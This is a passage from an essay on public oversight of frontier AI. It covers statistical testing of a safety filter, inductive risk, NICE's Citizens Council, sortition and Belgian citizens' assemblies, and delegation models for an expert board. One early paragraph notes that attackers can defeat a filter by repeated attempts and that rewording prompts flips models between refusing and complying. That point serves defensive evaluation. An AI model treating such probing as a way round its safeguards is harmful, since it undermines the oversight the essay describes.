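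Attackers can also keep trying. Someone who sends 10,000 different requests to a filter that fails once in 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The calculation also assumes independent tests, so 30,000 rewordings of a single question give much weaker evidence than 30,000 different questions. The tests should still include rewordings, because Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording or formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

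Then someone has to define a failure. A model might name the right laboratory equipment but leave out a crucial step, or repeat something already in a textbook. If graders count three such answers in 30,000 as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.6 in 10,000, and the filter doesn't pass. It passes if they count none of them.

### Inductive risk

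Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, a decision that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

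If Rudner is right, the standard division can't work as intended. The assembly gives the board a number and expects a factual answer, but the board has to make further value judgements before it can answer.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A board could easily follow this advice on the confidence level by publishing its results at 95%, 99% and 99.9%. But it couldn't avoid choosing test cases and grading answers, because it has to do both before it has a probability to report.

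Heather Douglas made this point in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. The last group, which the paper industry had commissioned, found fewer cancers than the original researchers. Some slides were borderline, and neither way of classifying them is neutral. Counting them as cancer makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes it more likely that industry will expose people to a harmful one.

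None of this means that citizens should grade pathology slides. Douglas herself thinks that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence, so a pathologist can't ignore an obvious tumour because the result would be expensive. To answer the objection in practice, a board must publish its value-laden choices and refer the largest ones back to the assembly. This is roughly the Red Book's advice to write rules down in advance, with a public body added to approve them.

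The obvious way to tell which choices are large is to rerun the verdict under each defensible option. If the filter passes at both confidence levels, on plain and disguised requests, and under strict and lenient grading, publication is enough. If one of these choices flips the result, the assembly should make it. For the filter, the work might divide like this:

| Choice | Who makes it | Reason |
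|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable failure rate | Assembly | It sets how much danger people accept |
| Confidence level and rules on retests | Assembly, once, in the mandate | They trade delayed benefits against missed dangers in every test |
| Which users the test requests represent | Board proposes, assembly approves | Specialists know the attacks, but the choice can reverse the verdict |
| What counts as a failure | Assembly states the principle, board writes the grading guide | Borderline answers are too many and too technical to refer one by one |
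| Statistical formula and sampling | Board, with published reasons | Mostly a matter of competence, unless the formula changes the verdict |

Because the board decides which options count as defensible, it can leave out an awkward one. An assembly that relied entirely on the board's word would never find out, which is one reason tools for controlling boards matter as much as a good mandate. Referrals also take time. A board could avoid some of the delay by asking the assembly about confidence levels and retests before any particular model is waiting for a decision, when nobody yet knows which company the answer will favour.

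### Four tasks for an assembly

Overseeing frontier AI involves other tasks besides setting test limits. A society has to state its values, including how much risk it will accept. When something goes wrong, somebody has to diagnose the technical cause, and somebody has to choose an emergency response. Afterwards, somebody should review whether the institutions acted legitimately.

In one natural allocation, the assembly states the values and conducts the later review. Experts make the diagnosis, because it needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share widely. In an emergency, officials act within bounds the assembly has set in advance.

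Diagnosing the cause of harm is the easiest task to defend leaving to experts. But a board that approved a model has a motive to blame something else if the model does harm, so different experts should investigate. In American aviation, one agency certifies aircraft and a separate safety board investigates crashes.

Reviewing past decisions also suits an assembly, but it depends on a good diagnosis of what happened and on the board having recorded its reasons at the time. Without those records, members would be judging with hindsight and could mistake a careful decision followed by bad luck for a careless one. Limits on emergency action work for emergencies that somebody foresaw. They help least in a new kind of crisis, when officials will want the most freedom.

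Stating values is in a sense the safest task to give an assembly, but the filter example shows that members can't do it just once. "One in 10,000" needed a confidence level, a population of attackers and a definition of failure, and members would probably not have thought of these until a board found they were missing.

The list also leaves out the most frequent decision, which is whether a particular model may go ahead. This is neither an incident nor an emergency, and under the standard division it belongs to the board, acting within its mandate. An assembly confined to the four tasks would have stated its values months before OpenAI released Astra and reviewed the release months after, with no part in the decision unless the board had to refer something back. That may be acceptable for most models, but it is much harder to accept for the first model ever to cross a company's highest threshold.

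### Britain's Citizens Council

For 13 years, a British health body gave lay people the task of stating values. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised the National Health Service since 1999 on which treatments to fund. Charlton (2019) explains in *NICE and Fair?* that NICE judges new drugs in two steps. In assessment, an independent academic group estimates what the drug costs for each quality-adjusted life-year it provides, meaning a year of life in full health or the equivalent. In appraisal, an independent committee weighs that figure against other considerations, some of them ethical. If the committee recommends the drug, the health service in England must fund it.

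NICE acknowledged that neither it nor its committees had any "particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people who use the health service, so in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people with no links to the service. Recruiters chose them from volunteers to give a cross-section of the population, so this was not sortition in the strict sense. *Better by design?*, a chapter of the book-length evaluation of the Council, explains that ten members, picked by lot to leave, were replaced before the fourth meeting. NICE was afraid that members would lose their ordinary outlook as they learned more about health policy.

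The Council dealt with general moral questions, not individual drugs. NICE says it set the question and its own board received the Council's report. Later subjects included how to count future costs and benefits (2011) and how to trade equity against efficiency (2014). Members didn't write the reports. After a three-day meeting on health inequalities in June 2006, for example, the company Vision 21 supplied the facilitators and Geoff Watts wrote the account on the Council's behalf (Watts (2006), *Report on NICE Citizens Council meeting*).

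Davies, Wetherell and Barnett (2006), in *Citizens at the centre*, evaluated the first four meetings of NICE's Citizens Council, held between November 2002 and May 2004. They observed and filmed the sessions, and the transcript of the first meeting ran to 28,857 lines, according to the chapter *Doing deliberation*. They also analysed the deliberation quantitatively, but ran out of time to do this fully for the fourth meeting. NICE and the facilitators changed the format as they went along. The evaluators gave NICE substantial feedback between the second and third meetings, so they were partly assessing the results of their own advice.

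Deliberation increased noticeably as the design changed, although important problems remained (*Reactions, reflections and reworkings*). The final chapter, *Reframing citizen deliberation*, gives a mixed verdict. Many people had come forward, members enjoyed the work, and several looked for other ways to take part in public life. NICE was unclear at first about what to do with the reports but found ways to use them. However, a reader looking in them for citizens' values, "set out and reconciled through deliberative reasoning", would be disappointed. This is a serious failing because the Council's purpose was to state values. The evaluation covers only the early meetings, when everyone was still learning, and the Council may have improved later.

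It still influenced NICE for a while. In 2005 NICE drew on its work for 13 ethical principles, and in the second edition, in 2008, NICE told committees that all guidance should be in line with them. One of the 2008 principles allowed NICE to restrict a treatment to people of a certain age or sex, but only in certain circumstances. Such general principles left committees a lot of room for judgement.

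Over the same period NICE was putting more specific value judgements into its technical manuals. From 2004 a committee could normally approve a drug only if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. In 2008 NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer. After patients and politicians protested, it introduced special rules in 2009 that effectively raised the limit to £50,000 for treatments at the end of life. Charlton says the origins of such rules are unclear, in contrast with the principles that citizens had helped to write.

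Value choices were also hidden in assessment, the supposedly technical half. In 1999 NICE's manual let committees consider a drug's effect on economic productivity, but later editions excluded it. NICE also went from suggesting a particular questionnaire for measuring patients' health to demanding evidence from anyone who didn't use it, although some critics argue that the questionnaire undervalues mental health. These choices are equivalent to the filter's grading guide. Once a choice was in the manual, committees could no longer deliberate about it, though each choice may have been reasonable, and standard methods make decisions about different drugs easier to compare.

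The Council used to meet once or twice a year but has not met since 2015. Several of the eight people Charlton interviewed thought that committees no longer regularly consulted the 2008 principles. Eight interviews are weak evidence about daily practice, but her comparison of 32 policy documents is stronger evidence of the shift from broad principles to detailed rules. In a follow-up, *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, she writes that the 2008 document had until recently been NICE's public statement of its approach.

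NICE created the Council, chose its questions and could let it lapse by not calling another meeting. The Council advised an expert body but could not give that body a mandate or review its conduct, so its history is better evidence about lay advice than about lay authority. Still, it shows how a division of decisions between citizens and experts can fail even when nobody attacks it. Value choices kept arising in the technical work, and they reached the citizens only if NICE sent them.

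Public deliberation at NICE continued after the Council ended. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal from December 2020 for a new programme, NICE Listens, which NICE now uses to learn what the public thinks about moral and social questions. In autumn 2022, the firm Basis Research ran one of the programme's dialogues, bringing 23 people together for three online workshops on making health care more environmentally sustainable. A group like that can give a considered answer to the question it is asked, but it has no standing members who could notice, ten years later, that a manual now gives a different answer.

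## Who should sit in the oversight assembly?

NICE set up its Citizens Council and later let it lapse. A body that oversees experts needs members whom the experts can't choose or outlast. There are four plausible kinds of member.

| Body | Whom it represents | Who can remove its members | How long it lasts | Who can lobby it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected committee | Voters, by way of parties | Voters at the next election, party leaders sooner | Usually one parliamentary term | Anyone with access to politicians, for years at a time |
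| Citizens' assembly | Residents, by resembling them | Normally nobody, once it has begun | Days or months, though a standing council can be permanent | Mainly people who can reach the organisers or the witnesses |
| Forum of organised interests | The members of the groups invited | Each group can replace its own delegate | Often many years | Its members are lobbyists themselves |
| Mixed body | Voters and residents | Voters can remove the politicians only | Four or five days in Brussels | Anyone who can reach the politicians |

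An elected committee has the strongest claim to make binding decisions because voters can remove its members. But few people vote based on a candidate's views on AI, so the threat of removal is weak on this subject. Politicians also want donations, local jobs and re-election, and developers can appeal to those interests.

Assembly members chosen by lot don't have to seek re-election, and lobbyists don't know who they are until the draw. But nobody can punish them for a careless decision, and anyone hoping to sway them will try to influence the officials who choose the question and the witnesses.

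A forum of organised interests might seat developers, trade unions, consumer groups and safety campaigners. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how people with competing interests settled the design of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to American patients. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. It took them about ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. Members know the subject and have to live with the result. But the forum leaves out people who belong to no group, and a rich company can send better-prepared delegates than a small charity.

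In a mixed body, politicians deliberate alongside residents, in the hope that they will defend the recommendations in parliament afterwards.

### How a draw works

Organisers usually select a citizens' assembly in two stages. They send invitations to thousands of people picked at random, then draw the assembly at random, subject to quotas, from those who accept (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*).

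The first bias arises when people decide whether to accept an invitation. On average, only about 5% do, according to Niessen and Reuchamps (2020) in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. The legal scholar Clarenne (2023) points out in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* that volunteers tend to be better educated and more politically active than their neighbours.

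Quotas correct for this by setting a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. An assembly of 100 for the state of Wisconsin might need 40–44 Democrats, 40–44 Republicans and 12–20 undecided voters, along with 30–36 people who have a college degree. But quotas correct only for what organisers measure. Suppose a fifth of residents are very worried about AI, and 10% of them accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. The overall acceptance rate of 5.2% would look normal, but worried people would make up 38% of the pool of volunteers. Quotas for age, sex and education would barely change that unless worry was correlated with one of them. The organisers of the South Korean reactor panel dealt with this by also balancing members' existing opinions, which is harder when many people haven't formed an opinion.

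Some selected members drop out, often just before the first meeting, when it is too late to recruit replacements. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. Organisers therefore keep alternates on standby. Some select a complete second assembly by the same method, and others add extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts.

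Assos and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing alternates. It uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates 300 sets of dropouts, and finds the alternates who would on average bring the assembly closest to its quotas. In simulations based on three American assemblies, choosing half as many alternates as members in advance worked as well as picking replacements from the entire pool after learning who had left.

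Those simulations assumed that the estimated dropout rates were correct. When the researchers tested the method on the actual dropouts, the estimates were accurate for only one of the three assemblies. In the other two, a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, though only one person had left one of those assemblies. Both versions usually beat the existing approaches. The safest lesson for organisers is to look for alternates with useful combinations of traits, such as a young tenant without a degree, instead of copying the original quotas.

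### Bad luck and supermajorities

Even an unbiased draw can leave out a group by chance. The probability that a group making up 5% of the population has no member in a random assembly of 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 100 members it falls to 0.6%. A single member also has little influence, and in 40% of random assemblies of 40, the group would have at most one. A quota can guarantee the group a seat, but only if the organisers think to set one.

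Chance also affects votes. Suppose 45% of the population would favour a proposal after hearing the evidence. A random assembly of 100 would still show a majority for it about 13% of the time. An obvious remedy is to require more than a simple majority:

| Support in the population | Chance that at least 51 of 100 vote for it | Chance that at least 60 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | 0.2% |
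| 55% | 82% | 18% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A 60% rule almost eliminates accidental majorities, but it also blocks four out of five proposals that 55% of people would support. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what happens when a vote fails. A high bar is cautious when the vote is on letting a board license riskier models, because failure leaves the old limit in place. In a vote on halting a dangerous model, failure lets the model keep running. The mandate should specify which outcome stands when neither side has enough votes, and the threshold for licensing riskier models shouldn't automatically apply to halting dangerous ones.

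A large assembly can use a lower voting threshold than a small one. The Korean panel's final vote of 59.5% would have narrowly failed a 60% rule, but with 471 members, the chance of a majority voting in favor when true support is 45% is only about 1.5%.

All these figures treat members as independent draws. People who deliberate together influence each other, and a slanted briefing could push most of them the same way, which no supermajority requirement protects against.

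### Panels that rotate

An assembly that oversees AI for years will need new members from time to time, and rotation can give small groups a turn. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) illustrates this with a panel of four. One group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. The first group gets two seats and the second gets one, so the two smallest groups can alternate in the last seat across two panels.

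Kalaycı and Micha want everyone to have the same overall chance of selection, and any group that makes up at least 1/k of the population to have a representative on a panel of k people. They also want the seats to add up across successive panels. A group with 1% of the population is too small to be guaranteed a seat on one panel of 40, but it would have one by the third panel.

It is hard to achieve all of this at once. Kalaycı and Micha found a method that represents groups both on every panel and among everyone selected so far, but its guarantee of how closely the representatives resemble their groups weakens exponentially as the number of panels grows. If organisers care only about representation among everyone selected so far, the guarantee does not weaken as panels are added. These are worst-case results, and real panels could do much better. The method also needs a measure of how alike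 two people are, so somebody has to decide whether sharing an occupation matters more than sharing a region.

Rotation helps most when the assembly revisits the same questions. If the first panel sets the risk tolerance and nobody reopens it, a group that gets its seat in the third year has no say in that decision. An assembly that rotates should therefore review its main limits on a fixed schedule.

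### Ostbelgien's permanent council

The first permanent citizens' body attached to a law-making parliament is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own powers over health and education. Its parliament voted unanimously for the model in February 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps, two of the experts who designed it, acknowledge that the idea came from politicians and specialists without any public demand.

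A Citizens' Council of 24 people decides what to discuss. Its members serve for 18 months and are drawn by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies, so they know how deliberation works. For each subject, the council writes the question, sets the budget, appoints the moderators and convenes a separate assembly of 25 to 50 residents. The council can exclude anyone with a very strong personal interest. Clarenne quotes the example of a road builder in a debate about roads, and an employee of an AI developer would have a similar interest in a debate about AI.

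The council aims for consensus but can choose an assembly's subject by a two-thirds vote with two-thirds of its members present, so 11 of the 24 can settle what an assembly discusses. Assemblies that can't reach consensus need a four-fifths majority with four-fifths of their members present, and they attach minority opinions to their report. If 40 randomly chosen people voted without talking first, a proposal with 70% support in the population would reach four-fifths only 11% of the time. Niessen and Reuchamps expect deadlock to be rare because deliberation usually brings people closer together. That is a good reason to use the rule for subjects like housing or nursing, but people who disagree about how much catastrophic risk to accept may not converge so easily.

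Parliament has something close to a reply duty, an obligation to accept a recommendation or publish reasons for refusing it by a set date. The relevant committee and minister need not agree with the assembly's recommendations, but they must give an opinion on each one and justify any refusal. They meet the assembly's members in public three times and report on progress at the last meeting, a year after the second.

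Clarenne explains that even this duty is on uncertain legal ground. In 2020 Belgium's Council of State, which advises on whether proposed laws are constitutional, accepted a similar plan for Wallonia partly because it did not oblige the parliament to debate the recommendations. Ostbelgien's law does oblige its parliament to debate them, and its sponsors had avoided asking the Council for an opinion because they feared a damaging one. Other countries would have to check whether their constitutions allow a reply duty.

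The parliament has since taken back some control of the agenda. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that the council must now choose at least one subject put forward by the parliament's Bureau, in which all the parties sit. Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, adds that the council picks from three suggestions. In return, residents no longer need 100 signatures to propose a subject, which they had rarely collected. Velghe and colleagues think the change could connect assemblies to decisions that politicians are about to make, but want researchers to watch how much control the parliament takes. Parliamentary control of the agenda would be a bigger problem for an oversight assembly, since politicians might prefer it to stay away from a board they had appointed.

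Ostbelgien had held seven assemblies by November 2025, according to *L'institutionnalisation (in)achevée du tirage au sort en Belgique* (Aerts and Grandjean, 2025). Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that the parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four, in full or in modified form. Seven of the first assembly's 14 recommendations on care had an effect, and the results included scholarships for student nurses and relatives' councils in care homes. Twenty of the third assembly's 45 recommendations on housing led to changes.

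Mehr Demokratie campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and its total counts both fully and partly adopted recommendations. Its *45 ideas on the future of housing* notes that there is still no official breakdown of which housing recommendations the government has carried out. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the assemblies. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits them with a ban on smartphones in schools that took effect in 2025, but the Netherlands and other countries were restricting phones in schools at around the same time. The nurses' scholarships are better evidence because they match a specific recommendation to make training cheaper.

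Some early recommendations failed because they were too vague or because the policy already existed. Velghe and colleagues describe two improvements. Assemblies now explain their reasons more fully, so lawmakers can use an idea even if its wording doesn't work as law. Council members also meet ministers informally and attend committee meetings, beyond the written reports that the original law promised them. Follow-up is still slow. The sixth assembly's recommendations reached the parliament in November 2024, but the full chamber didn't adopt the final report on them until March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III*.

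### Brussels and its mixed committees

The Brussels parliaments have deliberative committees that usually combine 45 residents, 12 of them aged 16 to 29, with 15 members of parliament. The subject comes from a party group or a petition with 1,000 signatures, and the parliament starts by drawing 10,000 people at random, according to Europe Goes Local, a network for youth work. Residents and politicians hear experts and draft recommendations together over about four days. They then vote separately, with the residents casting a secret, advisory vote and the politicians a public, binding one.

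The first committee, in 2021, discussed the rollout of 5G mobile networks, a technical subject that worried many voters. Critics accused Ecolo, the green party behind the committees, of using residents to avoid blame for an unpopular policy. Politicians could also use an assembly to avoid blame for an unpopular AI risk tolerance.

Simon and Vrydagh (2023), in *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*, interviewed 14 politicians, officials, practitioners and experts about the first five committees. The study therefore offers little evidence of how the residents felt. None of the 14 considered the committees a failure, and some politicians enjoyed working with colleagues from other parties without the usual fighting. But politicians knew more about the subjects and were used to debating, and some had a disproportionate influence. Simon and Vrydagh doubt whether the recommendations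 really came from the residents.

During the committee on biodiversity, residents wanted to protect the Friche Josaphat, a piece of open land. Socialist politicians pressed the head of the facilitation team to tell the residents that the subject was off limits, but the team refused. On two other occasions, the parliament reworded petitioners' questions without asking them, and the petitioners disowned the committees that followed.

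Brussels politicians must also justify what happens to each recommendation, according to Democracy Technologies. But Aerts and Grandjean found weak or no follow-up across Belgium's committees and panels. In Wallonia, a mixed committee spent 2023 and 2024 working on how to involve residents permanently in decisions. The government changed after the June 2024 election, and nothing came of it. The Brussels parliament, by contrast, has approved another committee, on street cleaning, with only two members opposed, according to The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels*.

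Ostbelgien's assemblies also went through an election in 2024. Velghe and colleagues attribute their survival to the law, which requires the parliament to hold them, whereas the rules of procedure in Brussels and Wallonia allow committees but don't require them.

### Deferring to strangers

Cristina Lafont's objection applies to any assembly whose decisions bind people who weren't there. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) argues roughly that members chosen by lot resemble the public when they arrive, but many change their minds as they study and deliberate, as intended. The rest of the public hasn't changed its mind, so it may disagree with the outcome. Outsiders can't assume that the same process would have persuaded them, because the members rarely agree. An opponent of the Korean reactors might well have ended up among the 40.5% who still wanted to stop construction. Since outsiders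 didn't choose the members and can't remove them, accepting the decision means deferring blindly. Lafont would rather use assemblies to challenge majority opinion and start public debates than to make policy.

Clarenne reports that Belgium's Council of State similarly holds that a good cross-section of the population is not a political representative, because nobody authorised its members and they answer to nobody. Clarenne thinks this goes too far. In his view, assemblies offer a second kind of representation, based on resemblance, which expresses what the public would think if everyone could deliberate under ideal conditions. Lafont disputes this claim, so it only persuades people who already trust the process.

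A better reply is that voters can authorise an institution without choosing its members, as they do with juries. Ostbelgien's elected parliament created the assemblies, can change their rules and makes the final decisions. This arrangement largely answers Lafont's objection, but it also weakens the assembly.

People can also have good reasons to defer to an assembly. The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that busy people already rely on others they trust for political judgements, and that assemblies could be unusually trustworthy guides because their members have no careers or parties to serve. For that to work, outsiders need to see the assembly's evidence, reasons and minority opinions. An assembly on AI would be able to publish less of its evidence than one on housing, so the argument would be weaker for AI.

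Rotation helps only in small places. Clarenne cites an estimate that a resident of Ostbelgien has a 67% chance of being drawn in a lifetime. That probably means being invited rather than seated, because even three assemblies of 50 people every year for 60 years would seat only about 12% of the population. In a country of 60 million, a yearly assembly of 100 would give each person about a one in 10,000 chance of serving over the same period, so nearly everyone would remain an outsider.

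Lafont's opponents can add that the public currently has to defer even more, to company executives it didn't choose either. That is a good argument for public oversight, but not for preferring an assembly to an elected committee.

### What about everyone else?

Another criticism is that enthusiasm for assemblies distracts from the groups that give ordinary people lasting political power. The philosopher John Dewey thought that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and organise to deal with it. Parties, unions and campaigns do this over years. Their members learn to bargain, stay loyal after a defeat because they might win next time, and can make trouble for a politician who breaks a promise. An assembly disbands after it reports, so there may be nobody left to object if the government ignores its recommendations.

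Ostbelgien's council is a partial answer, since it remains in place to ask what happened to each recommendation. But it has no voters or money behind it, and it depends on politicians' willingness to meet it. Unions and campaigns are better at making sure that politicians listen. However, a pandemic started with an AI model's help could kill anyone, including the many people no organised group represents, and people drawn by lot are more likely to speak for that unorganised majority.

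An oversight assembly for frontier AI probably needs more than one kind of member, though they should not all meet together. An elected committee should appoint, fund and dismiss the expert board, because voters can take those powers back. Residents chosen by lot are better placed to recommend how much risk to accept, and the committee should have to adopt their recommendation or publicly explain why not. Organised groups could propose subjects and call witnesses. Experience in Brussels suggests that the politicians should stay out while the residents write their recommendations.

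## How can an assembly control a board that knows more than it does?

An oversight assembly may appoint, fund and dismiss an expert board and still have to rely on that board to know what is going on. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and has slightly different aims, and then can't easily tell whether a bad result came from bad luck, poor work or the agent's own preferences. With frontier AI the problem arises twice, because the assembly depends on the board for information and the board depends on developers for access to their models.

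A board's aims can differ from the public's without any corruption. Specialists who have spent their careers on AI may value its benefits more than the public does, or may hope to work for a developer one day. Testers who expect to take the blame for a disaster may be more cautious than the public.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) divides accountability into three stages: information, debate and consequences. The agent has to explain its conduct to a particular body, which can question the agent and then pass a judgement that may have consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than that body can impose them. Audit offices, for instance, usually expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An assembly chosen by lot could work in the same way, questioning a board in public while an elected committee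 keeps the power to dismiss the board's members.

Consultation does not meet Bovens's test for accountability because it happens before a decision, while accountability concerns what someone has already done. An assembly that set a risk tolerance and then disbanded would have helped to make policy without holding anyone to account.

### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasted two ways of monitoring an agency. In "police patrols", overseers inspect a sample of its work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they write rules that let citizens and interest groups see what the agency is doing and complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress preferred fire alarms, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect of oversight. In their account, Congress preferred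 alarms because it wasted little time on cases where nothing had gone wrong and got the credit for fixing problems.

Complaints can mislead the legislators who receive them. A 2019 article by Lee Jongkon, whose abstract appears on ScienceGate, argues that interest groups may give legislators biased information and falsely accuse officials, which delays their work. A developer whose model had failed a test would have reason to do this. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long-running disagreement over whether delegating to experts amounts to abdication. Pessimists assume that experts will use what they know to mislead legislators, and optimists assume that oversight is enough to stop them, but neither assumption is safe for a new board on AI.

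For frontier AI, the bigger difficulty with relying on complaints is that outsiders won't notice some failures. Users will complain about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but if a board is too lenient in testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, nobody outside will know until an attack happens. Staff at the board or the developer would have to report the problem, and they would need legal protection and a direct way to reach the assembly.

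Inspections can fail in a different way, because random checks can easily miss a rare breach. Suppose a board makes 100 decisions a year and breaks its mandate in five of them. Inspectors who check 20 decisions at random have a 68% chance of finding at least one breach. If the board breaks its mandate only once, the chance falls to 20%. That one breach could be a disastrous approval, so inspectors should probably review every decision about models near the highest thresholds and sample the rest.

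### How much freedom to give a board

Economists have a standard model of how much discretion to give a biased expert. Suppose policy can fall anywhere on a scale from 0, a ban on new frontier models, to 1, release without special conditions. The right policy, θ, depends on technical facts that only the board can see. The assembly knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assembly's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The board always wants a policy 0.2 too permissive.

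If the assembly decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, and its expected loss is

∫₀¹ (0.5 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

A board with a free hand chooses θ + 0.2 every time. It is always wrong by the same amount, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040, less than half as much. (The model lets the board go past 1, which might mean subsidising a release.)

Now suppose the assembly lets the board choose anything up to a ceiling of 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, the board gets its way and the loss is still 0.04. When θ is higher, the board has to stop at 0.8, and the loss is (0.8 − θ)². Adding the two parts gives

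0.6 × 0.04 + (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3 ≈ 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029.

The best ceiling is 0.8 because the ceiling matters only when θ is above 0.6, and θ averages 0.8 in those cases. The ceiling is therefore the assembly's own best guess for the cases in which the board would otherwise go furthest.

Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that a range of permitted decisions is the best arrangement in this setting, as Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, recount. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the result, showing that a range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short proof of the formula for the loss under the best ceiling, b² − (4/3)b³, where b is the board's bias and is no more than 0.5. They also give the formula for a board that can only advise. Together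 these produce the following losses:

| Board's bias | Assembly alone | Board only advises | Board decides freely | Board decides under the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A biased board has a reason to exaggerate, and the assembly knows it, so the board's advice is less useful than one might expect. At a bias of 0.2, the board can credibly convey only whether θ lies in the lowest tenth of the scale or above it. The assembly then chooses 0.05 if the board reports the lowest tenth and 0.55 otherwise.

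The assembly should set limits on the board's decisions beforehand and leave decisions within them alone, though this will be hard when one of those decisions is front-page news. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually leaves the principal, here the assembly, worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The example suggests why. If the board chooses 0.5, the assembly can work out that θ is 0.3 and will want to order 0.3 instead. Once the board expects that, it will stop choosing in a way that reveals what it knows.

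### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the assembly knows how biased the board is, and the value of a ceiling depends on how accurately the assembly estimates that bias. If the assembly sets a ceiling of 0.8 and the board's bias is really 0.4, the expected loss is 0.088, which is worse than ignoring the board.

It also assumes that the assembly knows how likely each circumstance is, and for frontier AI nobody does. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. By that measure, no fixed ceiling does better than letting the board choose freely while the bias is 0.5 or less. The best rule has a cautious default, a forbidden zone just above it, and then a range of permitted choices whose limits the principal draws at random. Because of the forbidden zone, the board can leave the default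 only when it has a strong case. *Random Cap* (2026) similarly proves that a randomly drawn ceiling protects the principal better than any fixed one.

Randomising helps much more when the board is more biased. Under He and colleagues' formula, it cuts the worst-case loss only from 0.040 to 0.039 at a bias of 0.2, but by a third, from 0.25 to about 0.17, at a bias of 0.5. Few public bodies could defend telling a company that its model failed because of a lottery, and for a mildly biased board the gain is too small to justify trying. The hurdle for leaving a cautious default is easier to defend and more useful in practice.

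Ball and Gao question another assumption, that the board already knows the answer. Real evaluators have to do expensive research, and they have little reason to do it if the rules leave them nothing to decide. In Ball and Gao's model, the principal sometimes does best by forbidding the decision an uninformed agent would like most. For example, an assembly might bar an AI board from approving a model "with standard conditions", so that the board had to learn enough to justify stricter or looser ones. Ball and Gao also find that a slightly biased agent can be better than an unbiased one, because the principal then loses less by imposing such a rule.

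Finally, the model assumes that the board makes one decision on a single scale and that everyone can see what it chose. An assembly that reads that a developer has "adequate safeguards" can't tell whether the board chose 0.7 or 0.9. A ceiling can restrain the board only if the mandate defines it in terms outsiders can check.

### A measurable mandate

The Bank of England has one of the clearest mandates of any expert body. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, used this kind of arrangement as a starting point for *Unelected Power* (2018), his book on when democracies should hand power to officials whom voters can't remove.

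Under Tucker's principles, legislators should insulate a body from everyday politics only if they can state its goal clearly enough to monitor, the public's preferences are fairly settled, and politicians would struggle to stick to that goal themselves. There should also be good reason to expect the body's tools to work, and enough outside experts to judge its performance. The body shouldn't have to make big choices about values or about who wins and loses, and legislators need the capacity to supervise it.

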